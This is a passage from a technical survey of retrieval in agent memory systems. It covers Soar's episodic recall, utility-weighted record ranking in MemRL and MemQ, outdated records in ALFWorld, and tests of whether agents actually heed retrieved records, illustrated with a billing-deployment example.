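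Retrieval, unlike storage, is deliberate. The agent's rules write a cue, a partial description of the episode to retrieve, into a reserved part of working memory. They can add a negative cue that lists unwanted features. Nuxoll and Laird decided against spontaneous recall because the agent could not choose which aspects of the present to search with, and the program would have to search constantly.

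Once the cue is in place, Soar searches in four steps:

1. It collects every episode that contains at least one of the cue's end values, meaning values with nothing further attached to them.
2. It scores each of these episodes by how much of the cue it matches.
3. If an episode matches every end value, Soar checks whether the values are also connected in the way the cue requires.
4. It returns the most recent episode that passes this check. If none does, it returns the episode with the highest score, and the most recent one in a tie.

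The score in step 2 is:

score = balance × (number of matching values) + (1 − balance) × (sum of their activations)

Activation is a number that rises when the agent's rules use a fact and decays afterwards, so it marks the facts the agent is currently working with. The designer sets the balance between match count and activation, from 0 to 1. Suppose one episode matches three values with activations 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and another matches two values with activations 0.9 and 0.8. With a balance of 1, only the count matters and the first episode wins by 3 to 2. With a balance of 0.5, the first scores 1.70 and the second 1.85, and the second wins because its matches have higher activation. Matches with the negative cue lower the score.

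The structural check catches false matches that counting cannot. Suppose the cue specifies a locked table that the release also migrates. In one old episode, the release migrated the invoices table while another job had locked the customers table. The episode gets a perfect score because both end values are present, but the check rejects it because no single table has both properties. Cosine similarity has no equivalent step, and the two situations would probably have very similar embeddings.

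A search returns a complete episode with its match score and position in time, or an explicit failure if no episode fits. The agent can use the score to tell a close match from a poor one. It can also restrict a search to episodes before or after a given time, or exclude an episode it has already seen.

Soar's most useful commands for learning from actions are "next" and "previous", which fetch the neighbouring episodes. For example, an agent can find the episode in which it raised a lock timeout, then step forward to see what followed. Soar needs no field linking an action to its result because the order of the episodes links them. The time stamps in a memory stream also record this order, but the retrieval formula does not use it.

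This precision can make retrieval slow. In the worst case, search time grows with the number of stored episodes, and the structural check can become very slow when a cue could fit the same episode in many ways.

### What recall let Soar's agents do

The first tests used Eaters, a game like Pac-Man on a 16 × 16 grid with normal food worth 5 points and bonus food worth 10. The agent had no information about which food was better or how its moves worked. For each direction it could take, it built a cue from its current surroundings plus that move and retrieved the best-matching episode. It then retrieved the next episode in memory and read the change in score. It chose the move with the largest gain.

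*A Cognitive Model of Episodic Memory Integrated With a General Cognitive Architecture* (Nuxoll and Laird, 2004) describes a Soar agent that recalled past episodes to choose its moves on a grid. Retrieval worked poorly when Soar ranked episodes by the number of features that matched the cue. Each state had 31 to 36 features, but only the direction and the contents of the cell in that direction determined the right move. The cues for north and south differed in one feature, so the search often returned the same episode for both. The agent scored only moderately better than one that moved at random, and it did not improve over five rounds although its memory kept growing. When Soar ranked episodes by activation instead, the agent improved from round to round until it did about as well as one that always took the most valuable neighbouring cell.

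The same problem can arise in a language agent that embeds everything it currently sees. Most of a web page or terminal log is irrelevant to the next action, and a long page can match another long page for reasons unrelated to the decision.

The 2012 paper by Nuxoll and Laird tested a wider range of uses:

- In Eaters, the agent's predictions of what each move would earn rose from mostly wrong to nearly perfect as it gathered episodes.
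- In TankSoar, a tank battle with 200 to 700 possible actions at any moment, the agent used memory to choose its actions when attacking. It followed each retrieved episode forward for up to ten more, because a missile takes time to land. It lost its early games against a hand-coded tank and later beat it. It had learned to dodge missiles, to back away while firing, and to leave the enemy's sight when at a disadvantage.
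- Also in TankSoar, an agent that had run low on energy could no longer use its radar to find the battery. It searched for episodes in which it had seen the battery from its present position, and learned to reach it in about a tenth of the moves that a random search needed.
- Another Eaters agent moved at random for a while, then stopped to go through its episodes and turned them into rules. Its play afterwards was close to ideal.

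The researchers ran the Eaters tests five times and the tank battle ten times, and they say the results don't prove the benefits hold in general. Both games also suit the method because the same action in a similar state usually has the same result. The tank's success depended partly on the researchers, who chose which parts of the state went into its cue.

### Which text to compare

A language agent has the same choice to make about its key. Suppose the billing agent is deploying again and the migration has just timed out. It could search with any of four texts:

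| Key | Text in the billing example | What it finds | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | "deploy the next release of the billing service" | earlier billing deployments, before anything has failed | cannot distinguish a locked table from any other trouble |
| Plan | "deploy; if something fails, fix it and retry" | attempts that followed the same strategy | a vague plan resembles almost every other plan |
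| Current observation | "migration gave up after 5 seconds" | earlier cases of the same error | leaves out the goal, and its wording depends on the tool |
| Latest reasoning | "another job has locked the table, so the migration needs more time" | steps where the agent faced the same choice, even in another service | if the reasoning is mistaken, it may find records that share the mistake |

*SLEA-RL* (2026), a method for training agents with the help of stored experience, makes the case for the current observation in terms of information. The value of a record is how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about the best action:

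gain = H(best action | observation) − H(best action | observation, record)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The paper argues that a record retrieved using the current observation should give at least as much gain as one retrieved using the original task description. By step 20 of a household task, the room and the objects in it have little to do with the wording of the goal.

A specific key gives a larger gain only if its details bear on the decision, and in the early Eaters agent most of them did not. The observation alone can also be too narrow a key. An agent in a kitchen needs different memories depending on whether it came to heat an egg or to find a lamp, which is a good reason to combine the observation with the goal.

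A model can also rewrite the observation before the program embeds it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agentic Episodic Control* for BabyAI-Text, where an agent follows instructions such as "pick up the red ball" on a grid that it sees as text. Qwen2.5-32B received the raw state with the instruction and described what mattered in the state. Using these descriptions as keys instead of raw states raised the agent's success rate from 49% to 83% in one environment and from 30% to 52% in another. With descriptions from the other environment, the rates were 75% and 39%, still higher than with raw states from the environment being tested.

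They also tested the keys without running the agent. They took 300 states, 100 for each of three best actions, and checked how often a state's nearest neighbour had the same best action. With the rewritten descriptions, it did more than 95% of the time. A key should bring together situations that call for the same action, and this check measures that with little compute. A designer with a few hundred labelled steps from past runs could use it to compare all four keys in the table.

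### Retrieving at every step

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, combine several keys and search again as the task proceeds. Their database contains only successful trajectories, mostly the agent's own, and the agent puts the search results in its prompt as examples. The loop runs like this:

1. The agent searches with the goal alone and uses the results to write a plan.
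2. It receives its first observation and searches with the goal, the plan and that observation.
3. It reasons about the latest observation, with the current examples in its prompt.
4. It searches with the goal, the plan and this new reasoning, and uses the fresh examples to choose an action.
5. It executes the action, receives the next observation and returns to step 3.

After the first step, an observation affects the search only through what the model writes about it. Sarukkai and colleagues prefer to use the reasoning as the search key because it is in ordinary language, which a general-purpose embedding model handles well, while observations may be in a format specific to one environment. Since retrieval comes after reasoning, the model first reasons about an unexpected event with examples chosen for the previous step, and only then gets examples that fit.

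Their pseudocode matches records at two levels. It first averages the cosine similarities of the goal and the plan, and selects the 6 or 10 closest trajectories, depending on the benchmark. Within each trajectory, it finds the step whose reasoning is most similar to the current reasoning and copies a window of five steps around it into the prompt, so the agent also sees what came just before and after. This has the same purpose as Soar's "next" command.

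Because the goal and plan stay the same for the whole task, this procedure retrieves the same trajectories at every step and changes only the excerpts. If the most helpful step is in a trajectory with a different goal, the procedure never finds it. Shen and colleagues' subtask records for software repair address this problem by letting an agent find a similar edit inside a dissimilar bug report.

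Storing only successes also makes it safer to retrieve records by matching their reasoning. Suppose the billing agent thinks "a restart might release the lock", as it did yesterday. The closest reasoning in its store is in R2, where the restart failed. If R2 includes the outcome, the agent gets a timely warning, but otherwise it finds its own earlier reasoning for a restart and no sign that the restart failed.

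### Matching the structure of a situation

When the environment already reports its state as named values, a program can compare situations without embeddings. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2025) presents EpicStar, an agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build up an economy and an army over thousands of time steps. Its memory holds 4,592 moments from five games that a rule-based program had won. Each moment includes the game time, an action, and an observation that lists named items with a number for each.

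The agent takes all stored moments with the same game time as the present one. For each, it counts how many items and how many values differ from the present observation, rescales both counts to between 0 and 1, and averages them. It keeps the three moments with the smallest average. It usually executes the action from the closest one, and calls the language model only at intervals, to propose actions for when memory provides none.

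With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent won 75% of its games against the built-in opponent at level 5, compared with 60% for an earlier agent that repeatedly summarised the game. With GPT-3.5 Turbo at level 6, it won 15%, compared with 8.3% for the earlier agent. It used about a seventh as many tokens as the earlier agent.

These results provide little evidence about structured matching in particular. The GPT-4 Turbo figure comes from only 20 games. Wu and Hu took the earlier agent's win rates from its own paper and did not compare their matching with embeddings. The memories also came from a program that could sometimes beat opponents at levels 6 and 7, so part of the advantage may come from copying good play. The language models date from 2023 and 2024.

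For the billing agent, though, comparing fields would better distinguish failures whose text is similar. A migration that times out because a report has locked the table can produce the same error message as one that times out because it is rewriting a huge table. If each record has a field for what holds the lock, a program can tell the two apart. Embeddings remain the better choice for free text such as the agent's reasoning, and a designer can filter on fields first and then rank by similarity.

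### Deciding when to search

Searching once, at the start of a task, takes the least compute. It would have helped the billing agent, because "deploy the next release" is close to the goal in R1. It fails when the problem is unrelated to the wording of the task. Searching at every step, as Sarukkai and colleagues do, covers that case, but it fills the prompt with examples even when the next action is obvious.

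*Agentic Episodic Control* tests an intermediate policy. It defines a state as critical if the choice of action there makes a large difference to the final result:

difference = (expected return of the best action) − (expected return of the worst action)

Computing this would require a trained estimate of every action's value and a threshold tuned to each task, so the researchers instead ask a language model whether to retrieve a record. If it answers yes, the agent retrieves the nearest record and takes the action stored in it. If it answers no, a model chooses the action from the current state and a map of the places the agent has visited.

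Yang, Li and colleagues compared an agent that consulted memory only at selected steps with one that consulted it at every step. Both had the same records in memory, and the selective agent did better in all three environments. The gap was widest on UnlockLocal, where the selective agent succeeded 95% of the time. They suggest that records retrieved at unimportant moments interfere with good decisions.

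The agent's design probably exaggerates the effect. The agent executes the retrieved action without considering whether it fits, so each unnecessary retrieval replaces a reasoned choice with a copied one. An agent that treats retrieved records as advice can ignore those that don't fit. The experiment is good evidence against acting on memory at every step, but weaker evidence against reading it at every step.

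Other recent agents search once, then again when needed. *MementoGUI* (2026), a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, retrieves past episodes at the first step and refreshes them only when a learned gate triggers a new search. It ranks episodes by a weighted sum of screenshot similarity and goal similarity, and a model then picks the useful ones from the shortlist.

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (October 2026) lets the agent decide what to retrieve and when. The agent, which plays Minecraft among other things, writes a query over an index of episodes and then opens the frames it wants to see. For instance, it can look up the episodes around the time an action failed to find out why. This resembles Soar's deliberate cue and search by time, except that a language model writes the query instead of hand-written rules. The agent can also return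 to an old observation with questions that nobody anticipated when it was recorded.

A model that decides when to search can also fail to search. The billing agent evidently restarted the service without searching. As a simple safeguard, the agent's code can force a search at the start of each task and after every failed action, and let the model request others. A program can easily detect a failed action, which often marks a critical state because the agent must then choose between several repairs, of which perhaps one works.

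### Ranking records by how well they have worked

All these methods rank a record highly when it resembles the present situation, whether or not it has ever helped. For example, if the new failure follows the same course as yesterday's, R2 can be the closest match in the store even though it describes a repair that doesn't work.

*MemRL* supplies the missing information by giving each record a utility field, which holds a number called Q that the system learns from outcomes. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The language model's weights never change, because the system learns only which records to show it.

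Retrieval has two phases. In the first, the program discards every record whose similarity to the current task is below a threshold, and puts the closest of the rest on a shortlist. If nothing passes the threshold, the agent works without memory. In the second phase, the program ranks the shortlist by a mixture of similarity and Q:

score = (1 − λ) × z(similarity) + λ × z(Q)

The z is a z-score, which is a value minus the shortlist's average, divided by the shortlist's standard deviation. It puts similarity and Q on the same scale. The weight λ runs from 0, where only similarity counts, to 1, where only Q counts. The program copies the top few records into the prompt.

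After the task, the program moves the Q of every record it used towards the reward r, which measures how well the task went:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate.

In this example with made-up numbers, λ = 0.5 and the shortlist contains R1, R2 and a third record, R3, of a deployment that succeeded after a plain retry.

| Record | Similarity | z(similarity) | Q | z(Q) | Score |
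|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, raised the timeout | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| R2, restarted the service | 0.94 | 1.22 | 0.1 | −1.28 | −0.03 |
| R3, plain retry | 0.86 | −1.22 | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.55 |

The similarities average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.033, which gives R2 a z-score of 0.04 / 0.033 = 1.22. R2 would come first by similarity alone, but R1 comes first when Q is included, as it does whenever λ is above about 0.33.

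If the agent then retrieves R1 and the deployment succeeds (r = 1), with α = 0.3 its Q rises to 0.8 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.86. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so a clear failure (r = −1) would instead lower Q to 0.8 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.8) = 0.26. When α is this high, one bad result can undo the gains from many successes.

The z-scores have a side effect similar to that of rescaling in a memory stream. Suppose R3 had fallen below the threshold. With only two candidates, each z-score is either 1 or −1, however large the real gap. R1 would have −1 for similarity and 1 for Q, R2 would have the reverse, and with λ = 0.5 both would score 0. The large difference in Q would count for no more than the small difference in similarity. A designer who expects few candidates should use fixed scales or a λ other than 0.5.

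### What the MemRL experiments found

In the main experiments, an agent worked through the same tasks ten times while its memory grew, and was scored on how many it solved at least once. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, operating-system and database tasks, coding problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The table compares *MemRL* with MemP and with the same models given ten tries and no memory. MemP, the strongest baseline on average, turns past attempts into written procedures.

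| Benchmark | Ten tries, no memory (%) | MemP (%) | MemRL (%) | Gain over MemP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 92.8 | 91.9 | 98.1 | 6.2 |
| Operating system | 75.6 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 6.2 |
| Database | 92.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.4 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 3.6 |
| Coding | 57.7 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 2.5 |
| Average | 74.3 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 3.8 |

The column for ten tries matters because any agent solves more tasks when it can try each one ten times. On ALFWorld and the operating-system tasks, MemP did slightly worse than repeated tries without memory. The 6.2-point gain on ALFWorld also depends on the baseline. It falls to 1.2 points when compared with Mem0, another memory system, which reached 96.9%.

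On new tasks, with the memory frozen after training, the average gain over MemP was 2.8 points. The researchers attribute the larger gains on ALFWorld and the operating-system tasks to their length, since a retrieved record has to remain useful for many steps, and one that resembles the opening instruction may not. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have little in common, and the system did no better there (60.6%) than a version in which the agent could learn only from its own earlier tries at the same question (61.0%).

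Other experiments in the paper support mixing similarity and Q. Of the five values of λ tested, 0.5 worked best, and performance fell towards both ends of the range. Shortlisting five records and passing three to the model worked better than using fewer or more. Without the threshold and the z-scores, the agent more often failed tasks it had previously solved.

### A high Q does not show that a record helps

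The paper proves that Q converges on average. For a given task and record, each update multiplies the average error of the estimate by (1 − α), so with α = 0.3 about 17% of the initial error is left after five updates. Each new result still moves the estimate, but its variance stays below α / (2 − α) times the variance of the rewards. For a record whose tasks succeed half the time, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, this bound allows a standard deviation of about 0.2 at α = 0.3, so a difference between 0.5 and 0.6 means very little.

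The proof assumes that the model, the way it is judged, and the distribution of tasks all stay fixed. The distribution of a company's tasks doesn't stay fixed for long. If the nightly report moves to the morning, a longer timeout may stop being the right repair, but R1 keeps its high Q until the agent has retrieved it and failed a few times.

The more serious problem remains even if the assumptions hold. The system stores one Q per record, and the proof shows where it settles:

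Q(record) = sum over tasks of [expected reward on the task with the record × share of the record's retrievals that come from the task]

A record's Q is the average result on the tasks for which the agent retrieved it. Q doesn't account for how well the agent would have done without the record, so a record retrieved mainly on easy tasks gets a high Q even if it doesn't help.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent without memory solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. An idle record never changes the outcome, and 90% of its retrievals are on easy tasks. A useful record raises success on hard tasks to 60% but doesn't affect easy ones, and 90% of its retrievals are on hard tasks. Each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0.

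| Record | Q | Success on the same tasks without it | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

When a hard task is about equally similar to both records, the program ranks the idle one first. More data won't correct this, because both Q values are accurate estimates of the wrong quantity.

The similarity threshold can limit the damage when similar tasks are about equally hard, because records compete only if they resemble the same task. That is probably the case in ALFWorld, where many tasks are variations on a few types. It is less likely where the task text doesn't show how hard the task is. For example, two requests for billing deployments can read the same, yet one deployment succeeds on the first try and the next hits a locked table.

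*MemRL* reports that its agent succeeded on 21.5% of tasks when the retrieved records had the lowest Q values and on 88.1% when they had the highest, a correlation of 0.861. This could mean that Q identifies helpful records, but the same pattern would appear if Q identified records that come up on easy tasks. About 12% of the records with Q between 0.9 and 1 described failures. *MemRL* interprets these as near-misses with a useful lesson, and some of its case studies support that, but a failure record that the agent keeps retrieving on easy tasks would also have a high Q. The improvement in success rates over ranking by similarity alone is better evidence. It shows that Q helps overall in these benchmarks, though not that it ranks any particular record correctly.

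One remedy is to subtract the agent's expected success rate on each task from the actual outcome and update Q with the difference. This requires predicting difficulty before the agent starts. Sarukkai and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict success from the goal and the first observation. Given one task that the agent solved and one that it failed, the classifier gave the solved one the higher probability 77% of the time on database queries and 71% of the time on a crafting game, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to remove some of the confounding. The method would not work everywhere. They left ALFWorld out of this test because difficulty there depends on a room layout that the agent has not yet seen.

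A second source of error is shared credit. If the agent retrieves R1 and R2 together, follows R1 and succeeds, the update also raises R2's value from 0.1 to 0.37. R2 may have contributed by warning against a restart, or the agent may have ignored it. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity and suggests dividing the credit with methods from game theory, which would require many more runs.

### Passing credit back to earlier records

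Updating only the records that the agent has just retrieved also gives no credit to records that helped indirectly. Suppose the agent uses R1 to repair a deployment and stores the result as R4, which is clearer and has a better description. From then on it retrieves R4, and each success raises R4's Q but not R1's, even though R4 would not exist without R1.

Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, pass part of the credit back. Whenever the agent stores a new record, the program notes which records were in the prompt at the time and treats them as its parents. The new record starts with the average Q of its parents. After a later task, the program computes an error for each retrieved record:

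error = reward + γ × Q(newly stored record) − Q(retrieved record)

The retrieved record moves by α × error, its parents by α × γλ × error, its grandparents by α × (γλ)² × error, and so on. Both γ and λ are between 0 and 1, so the credit shrinks with each generation. This λ is not the weight in the ranking formula above. The program averages the updates, caps their size and applies them once per pass through the tasks.

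Suppose α = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, with no cap. R1 has a Q of 0.8 and is R4's only parent, so R4 also starts at 0.8. The agent retrieves R4 alone, succeeds and stores a new record, which starts at 0.8 too. The error is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.6. R4 rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to 0.98, and R1 rises by 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.045 to 0.845. If the agent had failed and received a reward of 0, the error would have been −0.4 and R1 would have dropped to 0.77.

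Liao and colleagues compared the systems on five benchmarks of coding, tool use and office-style work. For most of the benchmarks, they used newer models than those in the *MemRL* experiments. The table shows averages.

| System | Practised tasks, final pass (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| MemP | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| MemRL | 67.3 | 53.2 |
| MemQ | 71.5 | 56.2 |

In this retest, MemRL again beat MemP, by 3.5 points, on tasks it had practised, but scored half a point lower on new tasks. This pattern would be expected if Q partly reflects which practised tasks were easy, although the half-point gap could also be ordinary variation between runs. MemQ scored highest on both practised and new tasks. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, its lead over the best baseline on new questions was less than one point, perhaps because a self-contained question gives an agent few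 steps in which to apply a remembered procedure.

It is harder to say how much of MemQ's improvement comes from passing credit back to earlier records. Setting λ to 0 stops this, and it lowered success on new tasks by 8.6 points on coding problems, 4.4 on function calls and 4.9 on data science. Setting γ to 0 also stops it and removes the newly stored record from the error as well, but lowered success by only 5.7, 2.4 and 3.7 points. If only passing credit back mattered, the two changes should have lowered success by about the same amount. Either the term for the new record does harm unless credit is also passed back, or the differences are partly noise, which is plausible on the coding problems, where results varied by about 3 points between runs.

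MemQ also occasionally picks records from the shortlist at random. Otherwise, it might never retry a record with an unluckily low Q, and that score would have no chance to recover.

The parent links show only that a record was in the prompt when the agent stored a new one, not that the agent used it. The method also doesn't correct for task difficulty, so a record that contributes nothing still earns a high Q if the agent retrieves it on easy tasks. Its descendants start with a share of that Q, and their successes on other easy tasks raise the original record's Q further.

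## How a retrieved record changes the next decision

Once a record is in the prompt, the model may imitate, adapt, avoid or ignore the actions in it. The record's utility doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, a designer has to examine how the model made the decision.

### Four uses of a record

When planning in CoALA, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one, or rejects them all and proposes again. It can evaluate an action with a hand-written rule, a learned estimate or the model's reasoning about what would happen. The agent can use a retrieved record at any of the three stages.

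| Use | Stage | In the billing example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar to imitate | proposal | the agent reads R1 and proposes the same command | copying a detail that no longer fits |
| Plan to adapt | proposal, over several steps | "find out what holds the lock, give the migration time, run it again" | leaving out the step that mattered |
| Warning | evaluation, selection | R2 shows that a restart didn't help, so the agent rejects one | rejecting an action that failed for another reason |
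| Evidence of value | evaluation | with a longer limit, the migration in R1 waited 22 seconds and finished | giving one case too much weight |

Soar's Eaters agent looked up the result of each possible move in its memory and used those results as evidence of each move's value. That works when there are only a few moves. A language agent can type almost anything, so it has to propose a few actions before it can search for what each one led to. If the billing agent proposes a restart, a plain retry and a longer timeout, three searches find R2, R3 and R1. This takes extra searches and at least one more model call.

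Sumers and colleagues found in 2023 that most agents went straight from the prompt to a single proposed action. One model call then proposes, evaluates and selects the action, and records meant as warnings appear in the same text as records meant as examples. Labels help to distinguish them. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) puts retrieved trajectories under separate headings for successes and failures.

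### Whole trajectories as examples

Imitation is the simplest way to use a retrieved record, because language models tend to continue patterns in the prompt. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to agents that operate a computer. Earlier agents received a written plan or a multiple-choice question about the next click. *Synapse* instead showed the model complete successful trajectories, with observations and actions alternating, followed by the current task in the same format. To delete a file ending in ".gif", for example, the agent typed the command that lists the files and pressed enter in a single turn, then waited for the list before choosing a file. Web pages were too long for the models of the time, so the system first cut each page down to the relevant parts.

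With gpt-3.5-turbo, Synapse succeeded on 99.2% of attempts across 64 simple computer tasks, using examples from only 48 of them. Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites, was much harder. On new tasks from familiar websites, the multiple-choice agent got 17.4% of steps right. Shortening the pages raised this to 25.2%, adding full trajectories to 29.2%, and choosing those trajectories by similarity to 30.6%. No version completed more than 2.4% of these tasks.

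Retrieval gave the smallest of the three gains, and that gain shrank as the examples became less similar to the task. On websites from unfamiliar domains, retrieval raised the score by 0.2 points with GPT-3.5 and lowered it by 0.2 with CodeLlama-7B. The Mind2Web examples were also human demonstrations, not records of the agent's own past. A current model would need much less help with the format of a click, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

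### A relevant record whose conditions have changed

A record can describe a success at the right task and still be out of date. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm such records do in ALFWorld. Their store held 252 successful trajectories from an earlier project that used an older version of ALFWorld's command language. A hypothetical record might contain "put mug 1 in/on shelf 1" when the environment now accepts only "move mug 1 to shelf 1".

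For each of 134 tasks the agent received the ten closest trajectories. The search results were the same in every condition, so any difference came from what the program did to the records afterwards. The repair step, called MATE, makes no model calls:

1. It removes the old instructions that came with each trajectory.
2. It splits the trajectory into triples of condition, action and effect.
3. It replaces outdated commands with current ones, using a fixed list of exact matches.
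4. It writes out as many of the records as fit within a token limit.

| What the agent received | Average tokens | Success, Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Success, Qwen2.5-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | none | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Raw trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Raw trajectories, cut to length | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full trajectories, commands updated | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
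| The commands from MATE's records, nothing else | 290 | 79.1 | 91.8 |

The smaller model solved 72.4% of the tasks with no memory, but only 20.1% when given ten relevant records of past successes. The length of the records was a minor cause of the drop, since cutting them to about 2,000 tokens raised the success rate by only 3 points. Updating the commands in the records changed 19 of 877 lines and raised the success rate by 62 points. The larger model's success rate fell less, and record length had more effect on it.

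The repaired records added 9.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger compared with no memory, but only the larger model's gain was statistically significant. The conditions and effects that MATE extracts showed no clear benefit over a bare list of commands.

Raw trajectories also hurt a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, whose success rate fell from 78.4% to 59.7%. It failed 38 tasks it had solved without memory and solved 13 it had failed. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reported that past trajectories greatly improved the same model's results in ALFWorld. The outdated commands probably explain the difference. When Li and colleagues gave the 14B model fresh trajectories in the current command language, it reached 79.9% with the raw versions and 76.9% with the repaired ones. Raw records also did better on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of planning trips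 under many constraints, where the 72B model satisfied every requirement in 11.3% of cases with full trajectories and 6.4% with MATE's shorter ones.

So the repair helps when commands have changed and is otherwise unnecessary or slightly harmful. Objects, settings and the state of the environment can also change, but MATE leaves the model to compare a record's old condition with the present. The experiment doesn't show that models do this reliably.

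### Checking R1 before acting on it

Suppose the company moves its billing service to a database that has no lock timeout setting. A migration now fails at once if its table is locked. When the next release fails this way, the agent searches its memory, and R1 ranks first because it has the same service and table, a similar error and a high utility.

If the agent imitates R1, it tries to raise a limit that doesn't exist. An error message would expose the mistake. But if the setting goes into a configuration file and the new database silently ignores it, the agent runs the migration again, sees the same failure and may conclude that 60 seconds was too short.

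A list of replacement commands can't help, because the new database has no equivalent command, and MATE leaves any command it doesn't recognise unchanged. The agent needs to test the assumptions in R1. Before it runs a command from a record, its code can collect the assumptions from the record's situation field and from the reasoning attached to that command, then check each one.

| What R1 assumes | How to check it now | Result |
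|---|---|---|
| The release changes the invoices table | read the migration file | true |
| Another job has locked the table | ask the database which jobs hold locks | true, the revenue report |
| There is a lock timeout, set to 5 seconds | ask the database for its value | false, no such setting |
| The report finishes within a minute | look up its recent running times | true |

These checks only read information, so the agent can safely run them before every borrowed command. Here the third check fails, so the program rejects the command and sends the agent back to the proposal stage. The agent can't use R1 as an exemplar, but R1 stays in working memory as a plan because its account of the cause, that the migration has to outlast the report, still holds. From that, the agent can propose waiting until the report releases the table and then rerunning the migration.

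The check can only test assumptions that the record contains. R1 doesn't name the database product, probably because there was only one when the agent wrote it. If its situation field had also left out the timeout, every check would have passed. It is therefore worth also confirming that any borrowed command or setting exists before using it.

### Whether agents heed their records

A higher success rate with memory doesn't prove that the agent used what the records contained. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with the records and running the agents again. With raw trajectories, they removed the content but left the heading, shuffled the steps, or substituted trajectories from unrelated tasks. With distilled lessons, they garbled some words, substituted generic remarks such as "Art expresses human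 creativity and emotion", or replaced the text with strings of symbols.

Agents depended heavily on raw trajectories. Emptying them or replacing them with irrelevant ones sharply lowered success on most tasks, while tampering with the lessons made little difference. This pattern held for four memory systems and was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

The result was much the same with ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, so the trajectories probably weren't just drowning out the lessons. On WebArena's websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when the researchers removed the lessons, but about as well when they replaced the lessons with symbols. Some of the benefit apparently came from having a block of text in that position, so comparing performance only with and without lessons may overstate the value of their content.

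This is partly because the lessons were vague. One advised the agent to refine its search query when the results were unrelated, which a capable model does anyway. The researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3-32B. The lessons had little influence, the trajectories had a moderate amount, and the current attempt had the most in the model's later layers. Neither kind of record mattered on factual questions, presumably because the model already knew enough. It answered 62% of one set correctly with intact records and 63% to 65% with tampered ones, depending on the kind of tampering.

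The study judges influence mostly by success rates, which is a weakness because a lesson might change an agent's steps without changing its score. The lessons were also generic, so the result doesn't settle what would happen with a lesson that keeps the condition under which it applies and points to its source, like the improved lesson from R1.

Lessons sometimes made the outcome worse. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent solved without lessons and failed with them. In some, the lesson drew the agent away from the user's goal. This accounted for 79% of such failures for Qwen3-32B on the shopping site. In others, the agent stopped early because a lesson implied that something must be there. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, between 27% and 33% of these failures came from trusting an outdated lesson about a page's layout, which is the R1 problem.

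The damage in ALFWorld is consistent with this. Agents follow raw trajectories closely, including the commands that no longer work. This tendency to repeat the actions in similar records also affects which records are worth keeping.

When a record arrives also matters. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents request records while reasoning and compared this with two controls. In one, the agent's requests returned nothing. In the other, the agent received records at random steps, about as often as it would have requested them. The table shows success in ALFWorld with ReasoningBank and with G-Memory, which stores both trajectories and lessons for teams of agents.

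| Model and memory | Records on request (%) | Requests, nothing returned (%) | Records at random steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, G-Memory | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, G-Memory | 88.8 | 85.8 | 81.3 |

The content of the records added between 1.7 and 8.0 points here. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model, memory and benchmark tested, real records at random moments did worse than empty replies at chosen moments. Stronger models seldom requested records. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 requests per task with ReasoningBank on all three benchmarks, so in that setup it effectively had no memory. Making no requests is the right choice if the model can tell when it needs help, which the billing agent could not.

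### Training a model to use its records

All the agents so far relied on prompting. Ferraz and colleagues instead trained small models (roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters) to work with retrieved trajectories. Each training example was a successful trajectory from a scripted expert program, preceded by two similar trajectories from the store. They used LoRA to train the models to predict the expert's actions. At test time, the weights stayed fixed and only the retrieved records changed.

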